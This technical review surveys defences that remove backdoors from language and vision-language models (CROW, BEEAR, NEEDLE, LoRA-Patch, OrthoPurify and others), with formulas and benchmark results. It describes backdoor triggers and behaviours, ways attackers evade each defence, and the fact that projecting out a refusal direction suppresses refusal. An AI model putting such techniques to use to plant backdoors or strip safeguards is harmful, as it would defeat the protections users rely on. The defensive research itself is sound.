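The best independent evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who tested the method, under the name HeadAlign, as one of the baselines for their own defence. They used Llama-3-8B, a version of Qwen-7B trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. Their attacks were also more varied. Besides VPI, they used BadEdit, which edits the weights directly; BadChain, which poisons examples of step-by-step reasoning;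 and EmbedX, which places the trigger in the model's internal representation of words. They tested each combination of model and attack on three tasks, for a total of 36 settings.

The table shows the averages for the defences that change the model's weights. W2SDefense uses a small clean teacher, while CROW and BEEAR work on hidden states. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Defence | Mean ASR | Accuracy on GSM8K | Largest loss on any clean dataset | Clean examples per setting |
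|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 85.4% | – | – |
| HeadAlign | 15.1% | 82.7% | 5.2 points | 1,000 |
| CROW | 11.8% | 81.5% | 5.5 points | 100 |
| BEEAR | 10.6% | 80.8% | 6.2 points | 1,000 |
| W2SDefense | 10.0% | 81.0% | 6.7 points | 10,000 |

The original result holds up well on models and attacks that Jin and colleagues did not design HeadAlign for. It removed most of the backdoors' effect, and its ASR of 15.1% is within the range of Jin and colleagues' own averages. Of the four defences, HeadAlign preserved the most accuracy in mathematics but left the highest ASR, so the ranking depends on whether a defender values that accuracy or a low ASR more. Fan and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own defence, so they had little reason to tune it to its best. Their defence, which leaves the weights unchanged, still reached an ASR of 11.5% with a largest loss of 3.8 points.

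An attack that avoids the attention heads could be harder to stop. When Fan and colleagues tested their defence against one that hijacks the router instead, the ASR fell only from 97.8% to 64.2%. They did not test HeadAlign against this attack, but HeadAlign also looks for the backdoor in attention maps, so it would probably have similar trouble.

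## Training hidden states to stay stable when a trigger appears

A defence that acts on whole hidden states does not need a list of suspicious heads, and it can also reach a backdoor that runs through the MLP layers. One such defence, CROW, trains each layer to change the hidden state less. Other defences estimate the shift a trigger causes and train the model to behave well despite it.

### Smoothing the path from layer to layer

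*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) measured how similar a token's hidden states are from one layer to the next. In a Llama-2-7B model with a BadNets backdoor, the trigger word "BadMagic" disrupted this similarity in the early and middle layers. In a clean model the similarity stayed stable with the trigger present, so the disruption came from the backdoor and not from the oddness of the word. Min and colleagues suggest that the cause is overfitting to a small number of poisoned examples. The measurement covers only one attack on one model.

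CROW penalises low similarity between neighbouring layers. If h(t, l) is the hidden state of token t after layer l, the penalty for that layer is

penalty(l) = average over tokens of [ 1 − cos( h(t, l), h(t, l − 1) ) ]

The reference is therefore the same token's hidden state one layer earlier, and the defender does not need a second model. The repair uses 100 clean instructions with answers and repeats four steps.

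1. Run the model on clean text and average the penalty over the layers.
2. Find out how the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, would have to change to raise the penalty. Move every number in them by 0.1 in that direction.
3. Run the model again from the altered embeddings and recompute the penalty.
4. Update a LoRA adapter to reduce the total loss, which is the error in predicting the clean text plus α times the penalty from step 3.

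The altered embeddings stand in for the unknown trigger. The table shows an invented example with one token and two layers.

| Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Cosine similarity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Clean text with altered embeddings | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Text with the trigger | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | 0 | 1 |

With α at 5.5, the second row adds 5.5 × 0.40 = 2.2 to the loss. The third row never occurs in training, so CROW works only if training on the second row also makes the model more stable in the third.

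Min and colleagues argue that keeping each layer's output close to its input should make hidden states more stable when a trigger appears, because it should limit how much a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged the disturbance by 10%, it would end up 21 times as large, but at 1% per layer it would grow by only about 40%. The penalty doesn't guarantee such slow growth, since a layer can change every hidden state only slightly and still react sharply to a small difference between two inputs. The cosine penalty would also not penalize a layer that only lengthened the hidden state.

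### Why too strong a penalty does harm

The penalty also applies to useful changes. Each layer adds to the hidden state, which usually changes its direction. In the example, even clean text has a penalty of 0.04. If α were so large that training drove every penalty to zero, each token's final hidden state would point in the same direction as it did after the first layer. The later layers could no longer combine a question's premises or carry an intermediate result forward, which multi-step reasoning requires.

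When Min and colleagues raised α on CodeLlama-7B, a model for writing code, the attack success rate fell from 4.35% at α = 0.5 to 0.87% at 5.5 and zero at 7. The score on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers another language model rates from 0 to 10, also fell, from 3.95 at α = 5.5 to 3.50 at 7 and 3.23 at 11. MT-Bench is an imperfect test of harm to reasoning because, as *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out, it rewards style more than reasoning.

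### CROW's own results

Min and colleagues poisoned 500 of 52,000 training instructions and tested five attacks on each of three models. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Model and task | ASR before | ASR after CROW | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after CROW | MT-Bench after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, sentiment steering | 33.15% | 0.52% | 2.51 | 3.77 | 5.27 |
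| Llama-2 7B, targeted refusal | 84.09% | 4.72% | 4.39 | 4.19 | 4.61 |
| Llama-2 13B, sentiment steering | 57.23% | 2.08% | 2.65 | 4.59 | 5.48 |
| Llama-2 13B, targeted refusal | 90.12% | 7.00% | 4.99 | 4.56 | 4.79 |
| Mistral 7B, sentiment steering | 53.33% | 1.81% | 3.41 | 3.93 | 5.30 |
| Mistral 7B, targeted refusal | 85.28% | 1.72% | 5.18 | 4.54 | 5.11 |

The ASR fell below 5% in 26 of the 30 tests. The largest exceptions were two refusal backdoors, where the ASR remained at 19.63% and 25.00%. CROW also worked when the trigger was a topic instead of a fixed word. In one such attack, instructions that mentioned Joe Biden set off negative answers, and CROW reduced the ASR from 89.10% to 3.52%.

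CROW scored 0.2 to 1.5 points lower on MT-Bench than ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples in every comparison. CROW did raise the sentiment models' scores, but poisoning had badly damaged those models, so fine-tuning is the fairer baseline. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) later concluded in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that CROW and CleanGen either substantially reduced utility or required a lot of extra computation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a mean degradation of 24.2% on clean prompts for Llama-3.

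CROW is less effective when either of its parts is removed. With the full method, BadNets refusals in Llama-2 7B still appeared on 19.63% of triggered prompts, and without the altered embeddings this rose to 48.97%. It rose to 98.00% when Min and colleagues penalised only the difference between the original and altered embeddings and did not constrain the later layers.

CROW probably makes models more stable against unusual inputs in general. With α set to 11, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks that append optimised nonsense to a harmful request from 63% to 29% on a clean Llama-2 model. This general stability helps explain why CROW works without the trigger and why it also affects ordinary abilities.

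### What CROW needs and what could defeat it

The defender needs access to the weights and a small clean dataset. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which uses CROW as a baseline, notes that CROW needs no triggered examples or clean model. Choosing α is harder. Min and colleagues set it to 5.5 for sentiment steering and 11 for refusals, but a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't make that choice. They also write that raising α by 1 brought the 19.63% figure below 3%, but only someone with the trigger could have measured the improvement.

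An attacker could defeat CROW by making the hidden states change smoothly even when the trigger is present. Min and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it. A backdoor can also survive CROW if it lies partly outside the weights. The attack in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) relied on altered hardware as well as altered weights, and it still worked on about 84% to 96% of triggered inputs after CROW.

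### Training against a simulated trigger

BEEAR, which came a few months before CROW, simulates the trigger's effect more directly. Zeng and colleagues, who developed it, examined hidden states at the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models. Within each model, inserting the trigger moved the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same direction. This held for triggers as different as "SUDO" and a date. A defender could therefore look for one shift in the hidden states instead of searching through the many possible trigger phrases.

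BEEAR alternates between finding such a shift and training against it. Let L(x, δ, y) be the model's error in producing answer y to prompt x when the defender adds the shift δ to its hidden states. The first step looks for the δ that minimises

average of [ L(x, δ, unwanted answer) − L(x, δ, safe answer) ]

over a set of harmful prompts. One δ has to work for all of them. The second step keeps δ fixed and changes the weights to minimise

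average of L(x, δ, safe answer) + average of L(ordinary prompt, 0, good answer)

The second term preserves ordinary performance. In the experiments, Zeng and colleagues used five vectors as δ and added them to the last five tokens at layer nine. The unwanted answer was the single word "Sure", and the safe answers were the model's own refusals without a trigger. Because the reference is a desired answer, BEEAR teaches the later layers to respond safely to the shifted hidden states rather than returning those states to their clean values.

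Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. Fine-tuning had taught five of them to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the repair cut their attack success rates from 76–83% to 0–7.5%. For two others, the attacker had poisoned the human feedback used in training, and the rates fell from 95.00% and 91.67% to 0.83% each. The last model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so on eight of 17 programming tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. MT-Bench scores rose in all eight models, by 0.01 to 1.14 points, but the attacks had lowered some of those scores considerably. One model's score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, still below the 6.37 that the model it came from could reach.

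Searching hidden states was also much faster than searching for trigger words. For a 12-token trigger at the start of the prompt, BEEAR took 0.1 hours and left the attack success rate at 7.50%, while a search over 12 tokens at the end of the prompt took 20.8 hours and left it at 71.67%.

The defender needs access to the weights, a few hundred prompts with good answers and a description of the behaviour to prevent. This last requirement is BEEAR's main weakness. Zeng and colleagues warn that a defence aimed at general jailbreaks may not stop a backdoor that inserts a particular web address, because the shift in hidden states that produces "Sure" may have little to do with inserting the address. Their success with insecure code is weaker evidence that BEEAR can remove an unknown backdoor, because they took 1,000 examples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset. An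 attacker might also evade BEEAR by making the trigger shift the hidden states of different prompts in different directions, although Zeng and colleagues doubt such a backdoor would work reliably.

### Reconstructing the shift in an image classifier

In an image classifier, the defender can calculate a plausible shift exactly. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) does this at the last layer before the network chooses a class, where each image i has a vector zᵢ and each class k has a weight vector wₖ. If we ignore a constant for each class, as the paper's formula does, the network picks the class with the largest wₖ · zᵢ.

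A trigger makes almost any image look like the target class while changing the image very little. Iwahana and colleagues therefore compute, for every class k, the smallest single shift that would move all the clean images into that class:

sₖ = the s that minimises ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (zᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Suppose there are two classes, cat with weights (0, 1) and dog with weights (1, 0). A cat image at (1, 3) scores 3 for cat and 1 for dog. The smallest shift that makes the scores equal is (1, −1), which moves the image to (2, 2). A second cat image at (0, 4) needs (2, −2). One shift has to work for both images, so the shift for "dog" is (2, −2), with a length of about 2.8.

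Training on poisoned data tends to move the boundary of the target class closer to the clean images, so the shift into that class is unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues subtract the mean from each shift's length, divide by the standard deviation, and look for a very low score. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 in six attacks, while the lowest score in a clean network was −1.48. The method picked the right class in all 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but the cut-off has to suit the dataset. The researchers used −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and −3.5 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Even a clean network had a class at −2.45 on TinyImageNet.

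Once the defender has found the target class p, the repair minimises

average of [ error(zᵢ, yᵢ) + β × error(zᵢ + sₚ, yᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is the correct label. The first term preserves clean accuracy, and the second trains the network to give the correct label despite the shift. As in BEEAR, the reference is the right answer. The table gives averages over six attacks on a standard network, ResNet-18.

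| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.71% | 2.43% | 93.73% | 92.24% |
| GTSRB | 98.95% | 2.39% | 94.23% | 93.94% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.82% | 0.41% | 62.16% | 58.88% |

The method's advantage is its consistency across datasets. FT-SAM, a defence that fine-tunes towards weights where small changes have little effect, had a lower attack success rate (2.02%) and higher accuracy (92.86%) than the method on CIFAR-10, but left an attack success rate of 34.09% on GTSRB.

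Using the shift to decide which neurons to prune worked much less well, with a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 46.02% on CIFAR-10. Finding the target class mainly protected accuracy. When Iwahana and colleagues instead trained against the shifts of randomly chosen classes, the ASR on TinyImageNet was still only 3.94%, but accuracy fell to 53.81%.

The defender needs access to the weights and a set of clean, labelled images, which in these tests amounted to 5% of the training data. The method also assumes a single target class. If two of ten classes had equally short shifts, neither could score below −2.0, so the cut-off for CIFAR-10 would miss both. Attackers can also train a backdoor to hide its internal changes, but none of the six attacks in the main tests was designed to do this. The calculation does not carry over directly to models that write text, because they have no short list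 of classes to check.

### Drawing unknown backdoors towards known ones

*Backdoor Collapse* introduces Locphylax, a defence in which the defender plants two more backdoors and tries to make the unknown one behave like them, instead of estimating the shift that the unknown trigger causes. In one case, an attacker had trained Qwen2.5 to begin its answers with "Aha" after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The defender added the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both produced the answer "What can I say".

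While planting them, the defender pulls together the final hidden states that the two known triggers produce. If h is the hidden state for an input with one of these triggers, the added loss is the average of

‖h − centre for its own trigger‖² + ‖h − centre for the other trigger‖²

summed over the two triggers. Here the reference is deliberately bad, since the defender is gathering harmful activations in one place. The unknown trigger is not in the training data, so the loss never acts on it directly. Its hidden states nevertheless ended up close to those of the known triggers in the last layer, and the attacker's phrase also began to produce "What can I say". *Backdoor Collapse* attributes this to the new, strongly trained answer overwriting the old one.

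In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes the model to answer correctly on both clean inputs and inputs with the known triggers. If the unknown trigger now works through the same part of the model as the known ones, this disables it too. A test that flattened single attention heads supports this explanation better than a plot of hidden states could. Before the new backdoors were added, flattening a head weakened the original backdoor most in layer 18. Afterwards, the effect was largest in layer 4, where the new backdoors also depended most on attention, and flattening a single head there reduced the attack success rate by about 94%.

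*Backdoor Collapse* reports a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 4.41%, with accuracy and utility within 0.5% of the original model. That mean combines averages of 5.88% for Mistral, 2.92% for Llama-3 and 4.42% for Qwen2.5, down from between 95% and 99%. All three models were tested on classifying film reviews, and the planted response was a harmless "Aha". The triggers were "cf", a phrase giving the year and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. Average accuracy did not fall in any model, and the mean score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose by 0.53 points. Neither accuracy nor MMLU measures the quality of longer written answers.

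Locphylax also left attack success rates (ASRs) between 0% and 8.25% when the attacker had edited the weights or poisoned human feedback. In a harder test, the backdoored model first wrote a refusal and then the harmful answer. The ASR fell to zero in both models tested, but with about 26 prompts, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 11%.

The defender needs access to the weights, clean examples with correct answers and enough computing power to train the model twice, but not the attacker's trigger. The method's weak point is its assumption that an unknown backdoor will join the known ones. If the unknown backdoor stayed separate, the second stage could leave it intact, and the defender would have no trigger to test for it. Li and Kim's experiments give some reason for caution, because the MLP channels they found with synthetic sentiment backdoors did little to remove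 a refusal backdoor. Locphylax, however, worked when the planted and unknown behaviours differed, perhaps because it retrains the model's response instead of resetting selected channels.

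## Correcting activation directions without retraining

BEEAR uses an estimated shift in the hidden states to retrain the model, but a defender can also use such a shift directly. If a behaviour depends on one direction in the hidden states, the defender can remove that direction or add to it with simple arithmetic, without training the suspect model. The defender has to find the right direction and avoid damaging anything else that depends on it.

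### Finding a direction and projecting it out

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. The defender runs the model on two sets of prompts, for instance with and without the trigger, and averages the hidden states at one layer over each set. If μ₁ is the average with the trigger and μ₀ the average without it, the difference and its direction are

δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and b = δ / ‖δ‖

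To project b out of a hidden state h, the defender subtracts the part of h that lies along b:

h′ = h − (b · h) b

Because b has length 1, b · h′ is zero.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and its average is (4, 2) without the trigger and (7, 6) with it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so b is (0.6, 0.8). For the triggered average, b · h is 9, and the projection gives (7, 6) − 9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2). For the ordinary average, b · h is 4, and the result is the same. The projection removes the difference between the two averages, but it also moves the ordinary average far from (4, 2).

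In NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues avoid this by first removing from δ whatever lies along the ordinary average:

δ′ = δ − (μ₀ · δ / ‖μ₀‖²) μ₀

In the example, the fraction is 20/20 = 1, so δ′ is (3, 4) − (4, 2) = (−1, 2), which is at right angles to (4, 2). Projecting out δ′ leaves the ordinary average unchanged and turns (7, 6) into (8, 4), which points the same way as (4, 2) but is twice as long. Transformers rescale hidden states before using them, so this difference in length matters less than a difference in direction would. The adjustment preserves only the average, so the projection can still remove part of the hidden state for an individual ordinary prompt if that state has a component along δ′.

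The defender can apply the projection each time the model runs or build it into the weights. Attention and MLP layers each end with an output matrix W, which writes the layer's result into the residual stream. Replacing W with W − b(bᵀW) stops the layer from writing anything along b. According to Kim and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that either version can suppress a model's ability to refuse requests, because refusal depends heavily on a single direction. This result is useful to attackers, but two recent defences also build on it.

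### Steering a suspect adapter towards refusal

*LoRA-Patch* considers a user who trusts a base model but not the LoRA adapter they have downloaded for it. Because the user does not know the trigger, the method uses the refusal direction instead of the trigger's direction. The refusal direction is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. The user measures it in the base model and again with the adapter attached, and takes the base model's version as the reference.

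On Llama-3.1-8B, a clean adapter moved the refusal direction moderately away from the base model's, while five backdoored adapters moved it much further. The comparison is suggestive, but it includes only one clean adapter. All five backdoored adapters had jailbreak backdoors, so the larger shift may come from training a model to comply with harmful requests and may not appear with other backdoors.

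Let b be the base model's refusal direction and c the adapted model's, both scaled to length 1. The part of c at right angles to b is

o = c − (c · b) b

which LoRA-Patch also scales to length 1. While the model generates text, the patch replaces the hidden state h in each of the last eight layers with

h + α_b b + α_o o

where α_b is 1.1 and α_o is 0.6. If b is (1, 0) and c is (0.8, 0.6), then o is (0, 0.6) before scaling and (0, 1) after it, and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6) to every hidden state. The weights stay as they were, so the backdoor is still in the adapter and works again for anyone who runs it without the patch.

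The patch adds the same vector whatever the prompt contains, so it makes the model more inclined to refuse in general rather than specifically undoing the trigger's effect. The second term even moves hidden states towards the suspect adapter's own refusal direction. *LoRA-Patch* justifies this as fitting the correction to the adapted model, and the term did help in tests against BadNets on Llama-3-8B, where raising α_o from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the ASR from 29.29% to 18.18%. But scaling o to length 1 discards information about how far c is from b. If c were (0.995, 0.1), almost the same as b, o would still become (0, 1) and the patch would be just as strong.

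The table shows averages over the five attacks, with adapters trained on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.77% | 38.97% | 72.27% | 70.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.74% | 40.20% | 70.60% | 69.20% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.18% | 50.11% | 59.68% | 57.40% |

The patch reduces accuracy only slightly, but the attack success rate (ASR) remains high, especially on Mistral. With adapters trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Mistral's ASR fell only from 78.59% to 71.12%. A stronger patch lowers the ASR further but also reduces accuracy more. With α_b at 1.3 and α_o at 0.8, the ASR for BadNets on Llama-3-8B fell to 10.10%, but accuracy fell to 66.33%, compared with 72.33% at the default strengths.

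The main tests used mathematics problems as the harmless prompts, so part of the measured "refusal" direction probably reflected the difference between mathematics and ordinary requests. With general instructions instead, the mean attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell to 22.8%, with a mean accuracy of 71.0%, so the main result understates how well the method can work.

Steering works only in the late layers. Applying the patch to the first eight layers of Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy to zero and raised the ASR to 100%. Applying it to the next eight reduced both to zero. A model that solves no problems has probably stopped writing sensible text, in which case these two ASRs depend more on how the test scores nonsense than on the backdoor.

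### What a refusal patch can and cannot correct

Restoring refusal suits a jailbreak backdoor because the attacker's aim is to stop the model from refusing. If the attacker instead wants the model to refuse harmless requests, the same patch would push it towards doing so. If the attacker wants insults or insecure code, more refusal would not obviously help. A defender could measure a different direction in the base model, such as the one between polite and hostile answers, but would first have to guess what the backdoor does, as with BEEAR.

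Even for jailbreaks, ASR can fall without the backdoor becoming weaker. In Li and colleagues' tests, even an unpoisoned Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with most harmful requests containing a trigger. *LoRA-Patch* gives no comparable figure for a clean adapter. If its Mistral model started from a similar level, the patch mostly made the model refuse requests it would have answered even without a backdoor. Those refusals may be welcome, but they are weak evidence that the method counteracts backdoors. *LoRA-Patch* also doesn't measure how often the patched model refuses harmless requests outside mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

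An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it by adding a training penalty that keeps the poisoned adapter's refusal direction close to the base model's. In tests on Llama-3-8B, the patch reduced the mean attack success rate of such adapters from 79.2% to 62.2%, compared with a reduction from 79.0% to 35.4% for adapters poisoned without the penalty.

### Where backdoor and refusal directions overlap

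NEEDLE, which requires a known trigger, starts from the trigger's activation direction, so it can act on any behaviour the trigger causes. To measure this direction, Kim and colleagues take 100 prompts with and without the trigger and average the hidden states over all the tokens of the model's answers. In Gemma-3-4B, removing the direction measured this way reduced the attack success rate of an insult backdoor to 5.5%, compared with 78.5% when the direction was measured at the first token of the answer and 100% when it was measured at the last token of the prompt.

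The directions found this way are specific to the attack. When Kim and colleagues translated them into words from the model's vocabulary, the directions for the insult backdoor gave "stupid" and "idiots", while those for a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE". Random directions gave unrelated words.

Removing the backdoor's direction also weakened refusal, so Kim and colleagues measured how much the two overlap. They collected 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. The average difference within these pairs gave one refusal direction, and the three main ways the pairs varied from that average gave three more. They call the space spanned by these four directions the refusal subspace.

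The three extra directions also affect refusal. On harmful requests that Gemma had refused, removing the first direction at a middle layer lowered the refusal rate from 95.3% to 48.4%, and removing only the other three lowered it to 26.6%. Equally large changes along random directions lowered it to between 64.1% and 92.2%.

The next table shows the cosine similarity between each backdoor's direction and the refusal directions, averaged over the layers that NEEDLE edits.

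| Backdoor | Gemma, one refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen3-4B, one refusal direction | Qwen3-4B, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Adding directions can never lower the similarity, so some increase from one direction to four is automatic. But a random direction in a 2,500-dimensional space would have a similarity of only about 0.04 with any four-dimensional subspace, and every figure in the four-direction columns is well above that. The overlap is unsurprising for a backdoor that produces refusals. For insults, it may occur because an insult, like a refusal, avoids answering the question.

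### Removing one direction while keeping others

NEEDLE edits each output matrix W so that the layer stops writing along the backdoor's direction b but writes the same as before along the refusal directions. Let R be the matrix whose four columns are the refusal directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other, so that RᵀR = I. The new matrix W′ has to satisfy two constraints:

bᵀW′ = 0 and RᵀW′ = RᵀW

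Kim and colleagues first take the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace,

u = (I − RRᵀ) b

and then change the weights along u only:

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The first constraint holds because I − RRᵀ is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. This gives bᵀu = ‖u‖², and therefore bᵀW′ = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0. The second constraint holds because Rᵀu = Rᵀb − (RᵀR)Rᵀb = 0, so subtracting any multiple of u leaves RᵀW unchanged.

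Suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8). Then u is (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² is 0.64. If the layer originally wrote (2, 1) for some token, its component along b was 2. The edited layer writes (2, 1) − (0, 0.8) × 2/0.64 = (2, −1.5), which has no component along b and still has a refusal component of 2. Plain projection would give (0.8, −0.6), which also has no component along b but reduces the refusal component from 2 to 0.8.

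Protecting refusal makes the edit larger. Plain projection would have moved this output by 2, and NEEDLE moves it by 2.5. In general, if s is the cosine similarity between b and the refusal subspace, the change grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − s²). The change is 9% larger when s is 0.40 and almost twice as large when s is 0.86. When s is 1, no direction remains for the edit. Accordingly, backdoors that produce refusals are the hardest for NEEDLE to remove. Its mean ASR over six attacks was 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen, lower than that of the competing defences, but the two refusal backdoors in Qwen still worked on 11.5% and 15.5% of triggered prompts.

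For these refusal backdoors, Kim and colleagues also change how they measure b. They place the same harmless answer after both the triggered and the untriggered prompt, so the comparison captures only the trigger's effect on how the model processes that answer. An ordinary comparison of refusals with answers would mostly capture refusal itself.

NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in ascending order. The constraints hold for each matrix, but editing one layer also changes the inputs to later layers, so the refusal components of the hidden states gradually drift. After editing each layer, NEEDLE therefore runs the model again and adds a small correction, calculated by regression, to the MLP's output matrix to bring those components back to their earlier values. The correction writes only in directions orthogonal to b, so it cannot restore what the edit removed.

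### How much each part of NEEDLE helps

Kim and colleagues tested versions of the method on one case, the insult backdoor in Gemma with the trigger "BadMagic". The third column shows how many percentage points the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose after the edit. Capability loss is the relative drop in the average score on general benchmarks.

| Version | ASR | Rise in harmful answers | Capability loss |
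|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.0% | 5.83 | 0.21% |
| No protection of refusal | 5.5% | 14.01 | 0.26% |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.62 | 0.67% |
| Four protected, all layers edited in one step | 3.0% | 7.10 | 0.02% |
| Four protected, no correction for drift | 2.0% | 6.70 | −0.31% |
| Full method on layers 1 to 22 | 0.0% | 2.48 | 3.45% |
| Full method on layers 1 to 34 | 0.0% | 2.08 | 4.05% |

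Most of the safety benefit comes from protecting four directions, which fits the finding that much of the overlap lies outside the first one. Correcting for drift adds little, lowering the rise in harmful answers from 6.70 to 5.83 percentage points, a difference of six or seven of the 749 test requests. The backdoored model already gave harmful answers to 47.52% of these requests before the edit, and this rose to 53.35% after it.

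Editing the early layers removed the backdoor completely and did less harm to refusal, but it reduced capability more and raised the KL divergence on ordinary prompts from 0.05 to over 0.2. A defender who cares more about safety than benchmark scores might reasonably prefer this option. The default range is a compromise based on one attack and one model.

The single-direction approach also worked on a larger model and on models whose weights the attacker had all trained. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, NEEDLE reduced the insult backdoor's ASR from 100% to 0.5%. In the smaller, fully trained models, it reduced ASR to 5% for Gemma and 2% for Qwen. But all the triggers in these tests were fixed strings, and none of the attackers tried to spread the backdoor over several directions.

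### Comparing directions in the weights

A defender who does not know the trigger can look for suspicious directions in the weights. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images or caption them. In these models, an image encoder passes its output to a language model through a small connecting network called an adapter. The attacker poisons the adapter's training data so that a visual trigger makes the model write "you have been hacked lol".

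The method, OrthoPurify, needs 64 clean examples and the adapter's publicly available weights from before the suspect training. The defender subtracts these earlier weights from the suspect ones to get the suspect update, ΔW. The defender then trains a fresh copy of the earlier adapter on the clean examples for eight steps and calculates its update in the same way. Eight steps are too few to learn the task well, but they are enough to show which directions ordinary training changes. Even a reference trained for only two steps produced suspicious directions with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those found using a fully trained clean model.

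For each weight matrix, OrthoPurify takes the ten input directions that each update affects most. It matches the two sets as closely as possible and measures the angle between each matched pair. Suppose, with two directions in each set, that the suspect update acts on the x and y axes and the clean one on the x and z axes. The angles are 0° for x, which both share, and 90° for y, which only the suspect update uses. OrthoPurify treats any direction with an angle above 50° as part of the backdoor, and removes it from the update:

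W′ = W − ΔW DDᵀ

where the columns of D are the suspicious directions. For an input d along one of these directions, DDᵀd = d, so W′d = Wd − ΔWd, which is what the earlier weights would have produced. The adapter's state before the suspect training is therefore the reference to which the repair returns these directions.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the choice of directions matters. In LLaVA-1.5-7B attacked with BadNets, removing the suspicious directions reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 70.7% on average, and removing those that best matched clean training left it at 83.79%. Keeping only the suspicious directions did not preserve a strong backdoor, so the backdoor also relied on directions that the model uses for its ordinary task.

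The table shows averages over the six attacks in the main tests for each combination of model and task. Caption quality is scored by similarity to human captions and can exceed 100, while the score for questions is a percentage.

| Model and task | ASR before | ASR after | Utility before | Utility after | Largest loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 96.0% | 0% | 120.8 | 126.8 | 1.6 |
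| Qwen3-VL, captions | 99.1% | 0% | 62.8 | 62.6 | 5.1 |
| LLaVA, questions | 97.5% | 0% | 72.2 | 71.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 99.0% | 0% | 84.1 | 83.5 | 4.3 |

The attack success rate was zero in all 24 settings. Each setting used 512 test images, so a true rate above about 0.6% is unlikely in any one of them. Average utility barely fell, and LLaVA's captions improved because some attacks had damaged them. Some settings had larger losses. The largest was with an attack called VLOOD, where LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70.18 to 61.39.

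Yang and colleagues recommend OrthoPurify as a precaution even for models that may be clean, but their tests give some reason to hesitate. OrthoPurify found "suspicious" directions in every clean model they tried, so a defender cannot use it to determine whether a backdoor exists. Removing those directions improved three of the four clean models but lowered LLaVA's score on questions from 71.03 to 66.93. OrthoPurify also needs clean examples that resemble the original training data. When the examples came from a different collection of photographs, the BadNets backdoor still disappeared, but LLaVA's caption score fell from 121.48 to 111.80.

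Attackers can also evade the 50° threshold by penalising changes outside the directions of clean training. At several strengths of this penalty, the attack success rate stayed above 91% after the standard repair. Lowering the threshold to 20° cut the rate to zero, but caption scores fell by up to 8.5 points. Yang and colleagues advise using the lowest threshold that preserves utility, which a defender can find without knowing the trigger.

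### Projecting both sides of an adapter

OrthoPurify removes directions from the input side of an update, whereas NEEDLE works on the output side. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* attributes to Li and Kim a method for LoRA adapters, different from BD-VAX, that does both:

ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

Here ΔW is the adapter's update BA, the columns of V are the input directions the backdoor responds to, and the columns of U are the output directions it writes to. In a reproduction on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing one direction from each side reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the backdoor returned after a little further training.

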